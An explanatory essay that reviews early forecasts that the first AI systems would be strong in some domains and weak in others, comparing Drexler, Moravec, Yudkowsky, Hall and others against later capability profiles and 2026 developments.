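# Early forecasts that the first AI systems would be strong in some domains and weak in others, and how they have held up

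## What the forecast says and how it can be checked

Since the 1980s, many writers have tried to predict what the first powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems would be like. Some expected them to beat people at certain tasks while failing at others that almost everyone finds easy. Others pictured machine intelligence rising along a single scale, passing the levels of an animal, a child and an ordinary adult before reaching that of a genius.

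Events in November 2026 gave the old forecast new interest. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, after working with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there was still no car that could drive itself anywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and no robot that came close to doing what an eight-year-old can do untrained. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between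 Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports both remarks.

The driving half of that contrast is weak. People who replied to LeCun pointed out that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training before the first lesson, and that self-driving cars already carry passengers. The half about robots holds up better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, treats autonomous vehicles as the notable exception among robots, which otherwise struggle in unstructured surroundings. But Claude worked on the theorem, and quite different machines drive the cars, so LeCun was comparing branches of AI. The more interesting question is about the abilities of one machine. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility of a better test case, a model that can solve the toughest problems in mathematics but struggles to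 plan a wedding.

### Capability profiles

Checking a claim like that requires a capability profile, which shows how well a system performs on each of many tasks and how well people perform on the same tasks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the use of a profile with the example of a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts tells a coach little about the next jump, because the coach doesn't know how high the bars were. If the coach knows that the athlete reliably clears two metres and fails above that, the next jump is easy to predict. A single test score for an AI system, like the 85%, doesn't show how difficult the tasks were.

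Tasks are scored in different units, so a profile also needs a common scale. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose subtracting the human average from the model's score on each task and dividing by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts, roughly in the top 3%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below the human average, roughly in the bottom 16%. Morris and colleagues present this two-task profile only to illustrate the method.

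People are uneven too, and some tasks are hard for nearly everyone. Morris and colleagues therefore count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the usual human pattern, and as jagged only where they depart from it. Employers rely on this pattern, according to Prunty and colleagues. A firm hiring an accountant tests for accounting and assumes that the candidate can see, follow a conversation and reason about ordinary things, since nearly all adults can. AI systems share neither our evolution nor our childhood, so they have no such common set of abilities, and an employer who assumes they do may give a system a task that depends on an ability it lacks.

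A narrow system, meaning a program for one task or a small family of tasks, is uneven by design. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but cannot write or interpret a poem. Metz (2026) observes in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that calculators did not replace accountants. This unevenness is easy to predict because the makers chose it. The forecast is less obvious for general-purpose systems, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the *International AI Safety Report* as those able to perform a wide variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. A familiar example is a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text. The same model attempts proofs, wedding plans and poems, and its abilities could have improved together, as a child's mostly do.

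### The word "jagged"

The forecast is decades older than its present name. In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors posted a study of 758 management consultants, some of whom had help from the AI model GPT-4. They described a "jagged technological frontier" between what AI does well and what it does badly, meaning that tasks which look about equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts that the AI improved the consultants' work on one side of the frontier and harmed it on the other, and that the consultants had no obvious signal of which side they were on.

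Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers of the AI company OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on July 25, 2024. His example was that the best language models could solve complex mathematics problems but fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. According to O'Toole (2026) in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that the word "jagged" might have come from there. Most later writers still credit Karpathy.

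By early 2026 the word "jagged" was in official use. Bengio and colleagues, guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, use it in their executive summary to describe the capabilities of leading systems. In its account of Stanford's index, The Decoder (2026) reported that a "jagged frontier" persisted. The word's meaning has also broadened. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several kinds of jaggedness in recent papers: larger models doing worse than smaller ones on certain tests, accuracy falling when a model spends more steps on a problem, and performance collapsing as problems get more complex. These findings are real, but the old forecast was about differences between tasks, and only those differences can be used to check it.

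### Two meanings of "human-level"

People use "human-level AI" for two different milestones. A system is human-level at every task if it does each one at least as well as a person. It is human-level on balance if it is about as useful as a person overall, with some abilities above human level and some below.

Under the stricter meaning, a human-level machine is at least as good as a person at each mental skill. In September 2014, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argued that the first such machine would in practice be much better than a person at many of these skills. The argument appeared in *Superintelligence Reading Group* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes for readers of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The passage is now also in AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page that the project has updated several times. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost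 AI* (Grace, 2015) explains that if an AI's skills develop at different rates, then by the time the slowest has caught up with people, the others are far past them. A human-level machine built in 2015 would already have been far better than people at arithmetic.

Suppose a person scores 100 on each of five tasks, and an AI system scores 300, 150, 90, 60 and 10. The system's average is 122, which is higher than the person's, but it is not human-level at every task because it falls short on three. If all the system's scores rose tenfold, its lowest score would just reach 100, and it would be human-level at all five tasks with an average of 1,220.

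The size of the surplus depends on the assumption that all the scores rise together. Suppose instead that the engineers work only on the weak tasks and raise each of them to 100. The scores are then 300, 150, 100, 100 and 100, with an average of 150. The machine is still better than a person overall, as Grace's argument requires, but its average is 1.5 times the human level rather than twelve times. So the argument implies that there is a surplus but not how large it is. It also assumes that abilities are uneven, since there would be no surplus if they had all started level and risen in step.

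Grace set the looser meaning aside because it is hard to define. Companies already pay more for some machines than they would for a person, so a microscope might be superhuman in that sense. Similarly, whether the invented system is human-level on balance depends on whether one uses its average score of 122 or its median of 90.

Averages also mislead users. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with sagging planks between them. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing spends 80% of the way on the long planks, so the average gap underfoot, weighted by distance, is 6.8 metres. Doubling the pylons would cut the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of the way on the longer planks. As with the tenfold rise, everything improves but the pattern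 of strengths and weaknesses stays the same.

Cost also causes confusion, because a machine that matches a person at any price could arrive years before one that does so at a person's wage. The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 that AI Impacts cites use a definition that requires machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers. A date from those surveys therefore marks the end of the mixed stage, the period in which AI is ahead of people at some things and behind at others. Large effects could come well before that date.

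### Four claims in one forecast

The forecast that AI will be better at some things than at others can hardly turn out false. It becomes testable when split into four claims: that abilities would be uneven (unevenness), which abilities would lead (order), how long the mixed stage would last (duration), and how much such systems would matter during that stage (weight). A writer can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

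The claim of unevenness can be tested by ranking a long list of tasks by how many people can do them. The claim is true if a general-purpose system does far better than people on some tasks and far worse on others that people find about equally hard, and false if it passes everything up to some point on the list and fails everything beyond it. The scores have to come from one model. In April 2026 Karpathy pointed out that OpenAI's free voice mode fumbled silly questions while its best paid coding model could spend an hour restructuring a whole code base, as reported in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Those are different products, and many popular examples of unevenness mix products in this way.

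Predicting the order in which abilities will arrive is bolder, because the forecaster has to name in advance which will come first. The best-known example is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that reasoning adults find hard is often easier for computers than the perception and movement of a small child. If household robots had worked well before any machine proved a new theorem, that would have counted heavily against it. The order is difficult to predict even a short time ahead. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including useful household work by robots and mathematics problems that need novel insight. Nothing in the list suggested that AI would manage the mathematics first, but within nine months Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

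The jaggedness index used by Morris and colleagues can mislead readers about how long the mixed stage lasts. The index is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks, after the scores are converted to a scale based on human performance. On their two tasks it fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was above the human average on both tasks, so the mixed stage was already over for those two, even though an index of 0.91 still suggests an uneven profile. The index also counts any lead of more than three standard deviations as three, so it does not rise when a model extends its lead over people beyond that point on its best tasks.

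How quickly AI crosses the human range within one skill is a separate question from how long the mixed stage lasts. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asked how long it would take to get from normal human-level AI to an AI at the level of Einstein. Even if that crossing took a year in every skill, the mixed stage could still last for decades if AI reached ordinary human level in different skills at different times. A forecast of a long mixed stage gains support with each year that the same weak abilities stay below human level while others are far above it, and loses support if the weak ones catch up within a few generations of models. Metz notes that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had gone by April 2026, and expects companies to find new ones and fix those too. A fair test therefore fixes the list of tasks beforehand, because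 the mixed stage would never end if critics could add a task whenever a model failed at something.

The claim that AI systems could have large effects despite serious gaps in their abilities has the most practical importance and the least agreed measure. Grace warned in 2014 that predictions about human-level AI might come true before any machine strictly qualified as human-level. One reader who commented on those notes went further, arguing that a system with serious gaps could still be extremely dangerous, so checking whether a machine can do everything a person can is the wrong test. Large changes in science, security or employment would support the claim if they were caused by systems that still fail at ordinary tasks. The claim would fail if the missing abilities held everything else back, so that a machine with superb mathematics and poor judgement changed little outside mathematics.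 Calculators are a small precedent for that, since they surpassed accountants at arithmetic without replacing them. Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist whom Metz interviewed, gives a reason to expect the same in at least some jobs. Most jobs are bundles of tasks, he says, and where AI takes over only some of them, the worker may have more time for the rest.

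## What the early forecasters wrote, 1986 to 2015

No general-purpose AI system worked well between 1986 and 2015, so the writers who forecast uneven abilities had to reason from narrow systems, estimates of computing power, and ideas about how engineers might design a mind. Alongside their predictions, they described programs that were already running. Those descriptions don't count as forecasts, though people now quote a few of them as prophecies.

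### The programs they could already see

Expert systems, among the best-known AI programs of the 1980s, stored a specialist's knowledge as a list of rules and applied them to one case at a time. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford wrote in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. Specialists who rated its advice placed it among the experts in that field, but it was useless outside it. Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that a medical program faced with a broken bicycle might prescribe an antibiotic, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

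One possible solution was to write down the missing common sense. In 1991, Cyc, a ten-year project in Austin, Texas, was trying to do this, and its team expected to need more than a hundred million sentences of logic about everyday objects and actions. Moravec thought the details of everyday life would overwhelm the reasoning programs and computers of the time. Each new fact can interact with the others, so the number of combinations grows very quickly.

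Programs did much better at formal reasoning. By 1965 they could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers, and Moravec compared their work to that of college freshmen. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to television cameras and robot arms. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. They performed much worse than a six-month-old child, and Moravec described the result as a shock. The gap remained twenty years later. Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, had produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but somebody had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

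Later writers could also cite Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) as a "great, glorified search tree", meaning that it won by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Yudkowsky took more interest in Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that consisted almost entirely of rules of thumb. Some of the rules could rewrite other rules, including the ones that did the rewriting. Many of the rewritten rules crashed, and Eurisko deleted those and kept running. Yudkowsky called it the first truly self-enhancing AI, but added that it had no general intelligence.

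All these programs were narrow systems, uneven by design. Forecasters needed a further reason to expect a general-purpose system to be uneven too, and the four main forecasters each had a different one.

### Engineering before conversation

In the fifth chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building things molecule by molecule, the engineer K. Eric Drexler separated technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with people. The Turing test belongs on the social side, since a machine passes it by seeming human in a written conversation. In the chapter, titled "Thinking Machines", Drexler thought that automated engineering, in which computers turn a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help, might arrive before any machine passed that test. The first very powerful AI might therefore be excellent at engineering but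 very poor at conversation.

This is a real forecast, because no program in 1986 could do either thing. It covers the order of abilities as well as their unevenness, although the word "might" makes it cautious, and it gives no dates. In a letter for the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) suggested that the book had lasted because it explored "consequences of physics and broad principles" rather than the technologies and trends of its day. That made the book less likely to go out of date when expert systems fell from favour, but it also left readers with no way to tell how soon automated engineering would come. He also wrote that after twenty years "revolutionary advances in machine intelligence continued to await new ideas," so the forecast could not yet be judged right or wrong in 2006.

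Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was wary of this sort of prediction in his foreword to the book. He argued that nobody can work out in detail more than about half a century ahead which of several possible technologies will become feasible, because anyone who could see that clearly could probably build the technology much sooner.

Drexler returned to the subject in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how briefly one can specify something.) He worried that AI might begin to improve itself rapidly before anyone knew how to control it, so he proposed separating a system's ability to learn from the knowledge it has already learned. Engineers would use one AI system to rewrite a second and so produce a third. They would ask for the smallest system that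 still passes the same tests of learning, instead of a smarter one as they normally would. The smaller system would leave out vocabulary and most facts about the world, because these take up a lot of room and are easy to teach again later.

Engineers would then copy this learner, teach each copy a single speciality and control what information it received. Drexler's examples include a superintelligent theorem prover and a designer of hypersonic aircraft. The aircraft designer would have to solve structural, mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems together, but wouldn't need to know anything about politics. A narrow specialist can solve only part of most problems, so Drexler proposed combining several specialists into larger systems. He pointed to engineering teams and market economies to show that specialists can achieve very broad results together. He also warned that a system made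 of safe components could still be risky.

The appendix sketches a system of this kind for engineering. A "chat-and-sketch-bot" discusses the customer's requirements in words and diagrams, and another component turns them into a physical specification. Other programs then generate designs, test them in simulation and store the good ones in a catalogue. The components that deal with the customer do none of the engineering, so the technical and social AI described in 1986 are separate modules of one system here.

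Drexler's 2015 report proposes specialists that would be uneven by design, like a pocket calculator, so it should not be counted as a second forecast that succeeded or failed. It also gives a reason why a general learner might be uneven. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at *all* intellectual activities. Drexler objected in a footnote that this definition conflates learning with competence. People consider infants intelligent because they can learn, even though they lack adult skills. By the same reasoning, a machine could learn anything faster than any human and still be ignorant of whatever it had not yet studied.

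### Reasoning before sight and movement

Moravec's paradox comes from his book *Mind Children* (1988), where he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. He was describing what could already be observed in robotics laboratories in the 1980s, though people often cite the passage as a prediction.

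By 1991 Moravec had quantified the gap. He estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in very narrow areas of reasoning such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense. These estimates form a capability profile, but they mostly compare computing power, so they don't measure how often a robot would fail at a task such as holding a cup.

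Moravec based the low end of the profile on the retina, whose circuits he considered the best understood in the human nervous system. Its four layers of nerve cells detect edges and motion, much as computer vision programs do. He calculated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to match the retina's results at the same speed, which in 1991 took a world-leading supercomputer. He scaled this up to ten trillion operations per second for the whole brain, or ten thousand such supercomputers. For the high end he used the calculation of pi. William Shanks's 1873 result of 707 digits took him several years by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits in a test that lasted a few months.

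Moravec then made testable forecasts in *The Age of Robots* (1993), where he described four generations of general-purpose robot. He gave each a date, an amount of computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and an animal for comparison.

| Period | Computing power (MIPS) | Comparable to | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Perceiving, handling objects and moving about |
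| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating the world before acting |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

His example in 1991 was a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. The first kind of robot bangs its elbow every time, and the owner has to find it another place to work or beg the manufacturer for new software. The second kind bangs its elbow repeatedly but gradually learns to chop with the other hand. The third rehearses the recipe many times in simulation, so it gets the real dish right.

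While robots advanced through these generations, Moravec expected the rest of the AI industry to keep improving programs that reason. Those programs already matched people in some areas, and he predicted that in forty years, on computers a million times as fast, they "should be quite superhuman." Only then would engineers combine the two lines of work in one machine. This is the clearest early forecast of the order in which abilities would arrive, and it spans decades. Moravec expected the robots of 2000 to 2010 to interpret spoken sentences and read printed text, as personal computers of the time would, but he placed a full understanding of natural language near the end, in the fourth generation.

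The timetable rested on a belief that a lack of computing power was holding robots back. Moravec later explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had plotted the falling cost of computing and concluded that a $10,000 machine would reach ten trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Until around 1990, robotics researchers had been limited to computers of about 1 MIPS, although the price of such a machine had dropped from a million dollars to tens of thousands. By the middle of the 1990s, expensive workstations reached 100 MIPS, and robots began to do things they couldn't do before, such as driving long distances fast. That fits his theory, but software was also improving, so it doesn't show that faster computers were enough.

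In 1991 Moravec expected some first-generation robots, once cheap enough for households, to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) judged that the near-term projections in *Mind Children* had held up "pretty well, with one big exception": there were still no mobile robots to help around the house. In 1988 several small companies had developed robots for security, cleaning and transport that found their way by sensing walls and special markers. He had hoped that these would lead to machines that saw their surroundings and roamed freely, but customers weren't interested and the companies fizzled out.

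Two years later, Moravec (2000) restated this order in terms of work. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he suggested that computers might soon automate most of our informational needs, but that this would leave an even larger number of physical tasks untouched. He listed construction, repair, cleaning and transport among the jobs that people would still do.

The absence of household robots is evidence that Moravec got the dates wrong but the order right. He had described the difficulty of perception and movement more starkly than almost anyone, attributing it to evolution having spent much longer on those skills than on abstract thought, and he was still too optimistic about them. But the order was also easier to predict. Reasoning had been ahead of robotics for about twenty years when he wrote, and he expected it to stay ahead for another forty. Someone who knew nothing about retinas could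 have made the same prediction by assuming that this would continue.

### Programming before general intelligence

Yudkowsky's forecast in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) relied less on extrapolation. He found "no current grounds" for depicting an AI with "an anthropomorphic balance of domain competencies", meaning the same relative strengths and weaknesses as a person. He reasoned that the two kinds of mind would run on very different hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, whereas a chip can execute billions of steps per second in sequence. But the brain is extremely good at doing many simple things at once, and its cells have built-in support for recognising and completing patterns. An AI might therefore be fast at routine, step-by-step thinking and much slower at thinking that depends on huge numbers of parallel operations.

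Yudkowsky warned that a real AI would not necessarily share the advantages of ordinary software, such as not getting bored or distracted. He wrote that a real AI would be no more a computer program than a human is a cell. On its own, his claim about balance is hard to get wrong, because it rules out only one profile of abilities among a vast number. It becomes interesting when he names an ability that might come early.

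That ability was programming. He argued that evolution gave us no sense for code because our ancestors never had to write it. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who puts down one pixel at a time. If engineers learned how to build senses into an AI, they could give it one for code. Such an AI, he wrote, "may not need to wait for human-equivalent general intelligence to beat a human" at programming.

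Two years earlier, in the mailing-list message *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) had explained how a sense for code might work. A person reads a program line by line and forms an idea of what each part should do. Unless the program is very small, the reader soon loses track of the code and begins to reason about that idea instead. An AI with the right sense would see all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. It would notice a missing safety check as directly as a person sees the edge of a knife. To make this possible, designers might run every line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and let the AI perceive the overall pattern of results.

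Existing software only partly supported Yudkowsky's forecast. He noted that optimizing compilers, which translate human-written code into efficient machine instructions, had largely taken over this work from people because they never tire of it, although an expert might still do better on a short, critical passage. But he denied that compilers had a sense for code or that Deep Blue had one for chess. As he understood its design, Deep Blue did not detect features that recurred across the positions it searched. He also argued that a sense is helpless on its own, because it only supplies material for other parts of a mind to think about, and Deep Blue was not helpless. Since his forecast was about a kind of machine that nobody had built, he doesn't deserve credit for it just because narrow programs were already superhuman at narrow tasks.

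In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall agreed that built-in abilities could make an AI better at certain tasks, such as doing large calculations in its head. But he thought their advantage over learned abilities would be smaller than people expect. An experienced accountant, for example, uses a calculator so fluently that the numbers seem to flow through the fingers. And although people pick up speech without lessons and have to learn to read, with practice they read much faster than they can follow someone talking.

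If Hall is right, an AI gains little from a special sense for code. It might still become an excellent programmer early by learning to program the way people learn to read. So a machine that beats programmers while lagging behind people elsewhere would confirm the order Yudkowsky suggested, but not his explanation. To test the explanation, someone would have to find out whether the machine had anything like a sense for code.

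Yudkowsky and Drexler also differed over conversation. Yudkowsky used the term "infrahuman AI" for a system whose intelligence resembles ours but is well below it overall, and he expected that it might excel in a few domains. He suggested testing for this stage by whether people talking to the system would recognise a mind at the other end. An AI that could not communicate even in a primitive way, and could not learn to, would fail. So he expected at least basic conversation before general human-level ability, whereas Drexler had allowed that conversation might come after advanced engineering. Both views can be true, since holding a simple conversation is much easier than passing for a person, but the two men disagreed about whether talking is a basic part of intelligence or one speciality among many.

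### How long the mixed stage would last, and how much it would matter

Hall, who sorted possible AI systems with Greek prefixes, called the mixed stage "diahuman", from *dia*, meaning "through" or "across". In this phase, AI's capabilities are crossing the range of human intelligence. He rejected the term "human-equivalent" as misleading. Some abilities, such as chess, were already beyond the human scale, he wrote, while others, such as reading and writing, hadn't reached it.

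Hall's examples describe the AI of 2007, and they come from different programs. Deep Blue, the chess champion, could not read at all, and the programs that read badly were not chess champions. Hall acknowledged this, saying that "diahuman" refers to a phase of AI development and only by extension to an individual system. He thought the phase was just beginning, because some people, like the AI of the day, don't learn well and can do only simple jobs that someone has trained them for. AI at the core of the phase would be able to teach itself. Towards the end, it would also decide what it needed to learn, as the brightest people do.

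Moravec was much more definite about how long the mixed stage would last. If the gap opened in the early 1970s and his fourth generation closed it in the 2030s, the stage would last at least sixty years. Yudkowsky thought that AI would not stay near human level for long. In his 2001 glossary, he wrote that "near-human AI" might have "some transhuman and some infrahuman abilities" and, if progress was very fast, might exist only briefly. But in 2002 he called infrahuman AI a plausible "durable" kind of thing. On his account, a system far below people overall but ahead of them in a few domains could therefore last, and only the final approach to human level would be quick. Hall gave no dates, but he assumed that AI would probably be past the diahuman stage before human-equivalent robots became very cheap compared with human workers.

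Hall's view of the effects depends on that assumption. He expected the mixed stage to change little because it would soon be over. Diahuman AI would be valuable, he wrote, and would attract money and attention to the field. It might cause a stir in philosophy and perhaps in religion. But such systems "will not have a significant impact on the human condition." He allowed one exception. The economic effect could be large if the stage lasted long enough for falling computer prices to make robot labour much cheaper than human labour.

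Hall gave almost no other argument for this, but the later stages he described help to explain why he wasn't concerned. He calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI that could learn, the same software would run a thousand times as fast on hardware of the same price. It could read a book in a second with full comprehension and finish a college course in ten minutes. Beyond that, he imagined single systems as productive as the whole human race. A program that plays chess well and reads badly looks unimportant compared with those systems, but its effects could still be large by ordinary standards.

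Moravec expected robots much less capable than people to have large effects. He thought the second generation, with the computing power of a mammal but no ability to reason like a person, might become "the largest industry on earth." Cheap and capable robots, he thought, would eventually displace so much labour that the average working day would have to fall almost to zero to keep everyone employed. He worried about where people would get their income even if robots could not yet do everything a person can.

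Yudkowsky thought programming mattered because an AI that can program can improve itself. He described an early stage in which the AI does some useful work on its own code, but not enough to speed up its development. In the next stage, it takes over a significant share of the programmers' work, although progress still depends almost entirely on their creativity. After that, people and the AI make much the same kinds of improvement, but people are still better at it. All of this could happen before the AI matched people overall. He allowed that a chain reaction of self-improvement might in theory start without general intelligence, since evolution had produced human minds without having a mind itself. He still thought general intelligence was the better target for researchers.

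Katja Grace, too, left room in 2014 for large effects before any machine was human-level at every task. Hall was the exception, perhaps partly because of the examples he chose. Being superb at chess doesn't help a machine do anything else, whereas an AI that excels at engineering and programming can make better tools, including better AI. How much a mixed system matters therefore depends partly on which abilities come first, so a forecaster who was wrong about that could easily misjudge the system's importance too.

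The table sorts what each author wrote under the four claims. "Silent" means that the author made no forecast on the point.

| Author | Unevenness | Order | Duration | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Forecast: technical and social AI can develop separately | Forecast: automated engineering might precede a machine that passes the Turing test | Silent | Forecast: large, through faster engineering |
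| Moravec, 1988–2000 | Description of a gap visible since the early 1970s, and a forecast that it would persist | Forecast: reasoning becomes superhuman before robots match human perception and movement | Forecast: until 2030–2040 | Forecast: large, through robot labour |
| Yudkowsky, 2000–2002 | Forecast: no reason to expect a humanlike balance | Conditional forecast: programming may lead if the AI has a sense for code | Forecast: brief near human level, possibly long below it | Forecast: possibly large, through self-improvement |
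| Hall, 2007 | Description: chess above the human range, reading and writing below it | Silent on which abilities would cross next | Forecast: already beginning, and probably over before robots are very cheap | Forecast: little effect, unless the stage lasts long enough for cheap robots |
| Drexler, 2015 | Proposal: engineers would create narrow specialists on purpose | Silent: it depends on what engineers choose to teach | Silent | Forecast: large, through specialists working together |

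## The rival expectation that AI would climb a single scale

Other writers treated intelligence as one quantity that a machine could have more or less of, which would leave little room for a stage when AI was strong in some domains and weak in others. The idea is reasonable because people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. A teacher or an employer can therefore learn a good deal from hearing that someone is "clever".

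### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is the classic statement of this view. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, a definition that Drexler later criticised. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

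Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs only part of his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. A machine that was superb at designing machines could start the explosion even if it was poor at everything else. Good assumed that it would have the other abilities too.

Good placed ordinary and superhuman intelligence close together, as his remark about cost shows. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, though he gave no calculation for the factor of two.

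Yet Good also thought that until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, the best intellectual work might come from people and computers in close partnership, because computers were faster and more accurate at routine calculation and people had more imagination. He didn't expect that division to stay fixed. Many ideas that require imagination from an amateur chess player are routine for a master, so a machine could take over much of what looks like imagination by turning it into routine.

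Unlike Drexler, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use ordinary language fluently, partly because people would have to teach it much as they teach a child. He also expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network that learned from experience, and modern language models are networks of that kind.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky drew the picture that most later arguments refer to. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he described two diagrams from his lectures. The first is a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life. The second is a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, the two humans side by side, and it extends far to the right.

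He based his argument on the design of brains. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and only a few minor genetic differences, or "engine tweaks", may separate them. A chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. If designing the brain is the hard part, engineers who can build a village idiot have done nearly all the work of building an Einstein.

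The essay put no dates on the line, but readers took it as a forecast about timing. Scott Alexander gave a hypothetical timeline in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach an average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein on January 2.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction that put planet-sized brains at the right-hand end. But there could be a great deal of room above Einstein even if he were also far above everyone else, so the possibility of planet-sized brains doesn't answer Hofstadter's objection.

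Einstein's achievements are a better reason to put the two humans close together. According to *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, Einstein was only somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, but accomplished far more. His brain hadn't needed three times as much training as an ordinary professor's. If small changes to a brain can have such large effects, small changes to a program might too.

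Slate Star Codex quotes Grace's answer to this. Every generation is born with new harmful mutations, some of which impair the brain. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part will improve it. Such mutations may account for some of the difference between Einstein and the village idiot. If so, engineers can learn little from that part of the difference about how hard it would be to raise an AI from one level to the other.

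### From preschool to high school

In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner placed OpenAI's models on a single scale based on stages of schooling. He compared GPT-2 (2019) roughly to a preschooler, able to string together a few plausible sentences but barely able to count to five. He compared GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler, noting that GPT-4 scored better than the vast majority of high-schoolers on college entrance exams.

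Aschenbrenner plotted these labels against "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in software efficiency. Training GPT-4 took between 3,000 and 10,000 times as much raw computing power as training GPT-2. He expected effective compute to grow by another factor of about 100,000 in the four years after GPT-4, enough for a second jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler. He therefore thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

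The best evidence for his chart is that many scores rose together, without anyone having to build a separate program for each subject. GPT-4 often scored near the top of the human range on exams where GPT-3.5, released less than a year earlier, had been well below the median. On MATH, a set of high school competition problems, the best models got about 5% right in 2021, 50% by mid-2022 and more than 90% by 2024.

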